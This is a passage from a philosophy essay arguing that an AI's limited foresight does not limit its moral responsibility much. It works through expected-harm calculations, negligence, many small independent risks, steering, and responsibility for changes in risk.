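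The same formula works for harms. Suppose a company's decision adds one percentage point to the chance that a chemical will leak into a town's water, where it would injure 100 people a year until someone removed it. If r is 5% a year, the decision causes 0.01 × 100/0.05, or 20, expected injuries, half of them within 14 years of the leak. If the chemical is hard to find and r is only 0.1%, the decision causes 1,000 expected injuries, and it takes almost 700 years to reach half of them. How long the company is responsible depends on how long the contamination lasts, and little on how far ahead anyone can forecast particular events.

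### Harms inside the horizon

A predictability horizon limits how early a forecaster can see a harm coming, but serious harms can happen within even a short horizon. An AI that orders drugs for a hospital could kill a patient within an hour, and one that controls a dam could flood a town overnight. Neither would need to see more than a day ahead to foresee the harm. An AI that does many such tasks could therefore be responsible for a great deal even if its horizon was very short.

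The horizon also moves forward with time. In June, nobody can say where a hurricane will come ashore in September, but a few days before landfall forecasters often have a good idea. A company may sell thousands of heaters with no reason to think they are dangerous, then learn a year later that they catch fire. It may be blameless for the sales, but it would be at fault if it then failed to warn its customers. An agent that could not foresee the effects of an act when it acted is still at fault if it ignores them once they become foreseeable and it can still prevent them.

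A defender of the argument can correctly reply that its conclusion is only that responsibility is limited, not that there is none. But an AI under that limit would still be responsible for every harm it could foresee a few days ahead, which would not much reassure someone worried about how much a powerful AI might have to answer for.

### A million small risks

As with the lower flood wall, an agent can foresee a risk without foreseeing any particular harm. Suppose that an AI plans a million delivery trips, and for each one it chooses a slightly faster route that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone. The expected number of extra injuries is

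1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

If the trips are independent, the actual number will be between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time. The AI can predict this total with much more confidence than a meteorologist can predict rain next week, even though it can't predict which trips will end in an injury or who will be hurt, and any given trip will almost certainly injure no one.

If agents were responsible only for particular harms they could foresee, the AI would be excused for each trip and so for all 100 injuries. A rule that ignored any risk below 1 in 1,000 would have the same result. The American negligence calculation avoids this problem because it includes expected losses, however small the probability. If an injury counts as a $1 million loss, each faster route has an expected cost of $100, so choosing it is negligent if the slower route would cost only $20 in extra time. The result is the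 same for all the trips together, where spending $20 million would prevent $100 million in expected losses.

Making so many decisions also gives the AI better evidence. A human driver who took the faster route 1,000 times would have a 90% chance of causing no extra injuries, and might reasonably think the route was safe. An AI that planned every trip could expect about ten extra injuries in the first 100,000 trips on that route. If someone compared injury records for the faster and slower routes, they might well discover the danger while most of the harm was still preventable.

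The total is harder to predict if the risks are not independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI's maps contain an error that would cause an injury on 1% of trips. Each trip still has a 1 in 10,000 risk and the expected number of injuries is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that nobody gets hurt and a 1% chance of about 10,000 injuries. The AI could foresee the risk of a disaster and have the maps checked, even though it could not foresee that one would happen.

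### When an agent can steer

The argument also treats the AI mainly as an observer. An agent that keeps acting on a system can sometimes decide what happens in it, even if nobody could have predicted the outcome by watching. The manager of the fish pond, for example, can hold a chaotic population steady. If the manager kept it so low that the people who depended on the fish went hungry, the natural unpredictability of fish populations would be no defence.

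Continued steering lowers r, the rate at which events wipe out an agent's influence in Tarsney's formula, because the agent can undo those events. An AI that controlled something for decades could therefore be responsible for the results throughout, even if its forecasts reached only a week ahead.

A forecaster can also affect events by choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts. If the share of banks that fail always matches the forecast, announcing that each of 1,000 banks has a 90% chance of failing, rather than 10%, will make about 800 more of them fail. The forecaster only needs to know how people will react, and doesn't need to know anything about any particular bank.

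Tarsney imagines a more extreme case, a person who knows the exact chance of every possible result of every act but otherwise has ordinary human abilities. This person could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough scientific discoveries and correct predictions to convince them to follow it. Tarsney concludes that ignorance, not lack of power, is the main reason people can do so little to improve the far future.

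No real AI could have this much knowledge, partly because it could never measure the present world in enough detail. Steering is also difficult where feedback is slow or other people are trying to bring about different outcomes. But if Tarsney is even partly right, a better forecaster would have more long-term influence, and more responsibility, even though it faced the same physical limits as everyone else.

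### Responsibility for changes in risk

A defender of the argument could change its moral premise. In the original version, an agent is responsible for a harm only if the agent could have foreseen it. In the revised version, an agent is responsible for changing the risk of a harm, to the extent that it could have foreseen the change. This fits Greaves's definition of a foreseeable effect, which includes very unlikely events as long as one act makes them clearly more likely than another.

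The revised premise gives better answers in these examples. The AI is responsible for the added risk on the delivery trips, the company for the added risk to the town's water, and the forecaster for the bank failures. Someone who helps an old woman across the road is still not responsible for a dictator two centuries later, because helping her made no foreseeable difference to the chance that one would arise.

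Responsibility also covers harms that nobody can trace to a particular act. Suppose 400 people are injured when the AI chooses faster routes, and 300 would have been injured if it had always chosen slower ones. If nothing distinguishes the extra injuries from the rest, each victim can show only a 25% chance that the choice of a faster route caused the injury. A court that required each victim to prove that this choice probably caused the injury would reject all 400 claims, even though the AI's choices caused about 100 of the injuries.

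On this view, responsibility for most acts is still limited in time. When later events keep reducing the difference an act made, the expected harm adds up to a finite total, most of which comes early. Responsibility has no fixed end date, and the limit is very weak for changes that are hard to reverse, such as human extinction. A better forecaster might also find more ways to make lasting changes.

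The number of people and decisions has no such limit. With the same small risk as before, the expected harm depends on how much the AI does:

| Decisions | People at risk from each | Added risk per person | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 billion | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 million |

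Each of these injuries could happen within a day of the decision that caused it, so even an AI that can foresee only one day ahead could be responsible for all of them.

The revised premise may also bring back some of the original worry, because the blameworthiness measure treats failing to reduce a risk the same as adding to it. If a warning from an AI could lower a million people's risk of injury by 1 in 10,000, staying silent would be as blameworthy as the million faster routes. The measure reduces blame when the better alternative is burdensome, but sending a warning might be almost no burden to an AI.

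Someone who finds this too demanding can appeal to other moral principles. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, that other people's free choices can reduce an agent's responsibility, or that adults have a right to take some risks without interference. These principles might well limit an AI's responsibility, but they would apply equally to an AI that could foresee everything, so they do not support the claim that limited foresight limits responsibility.
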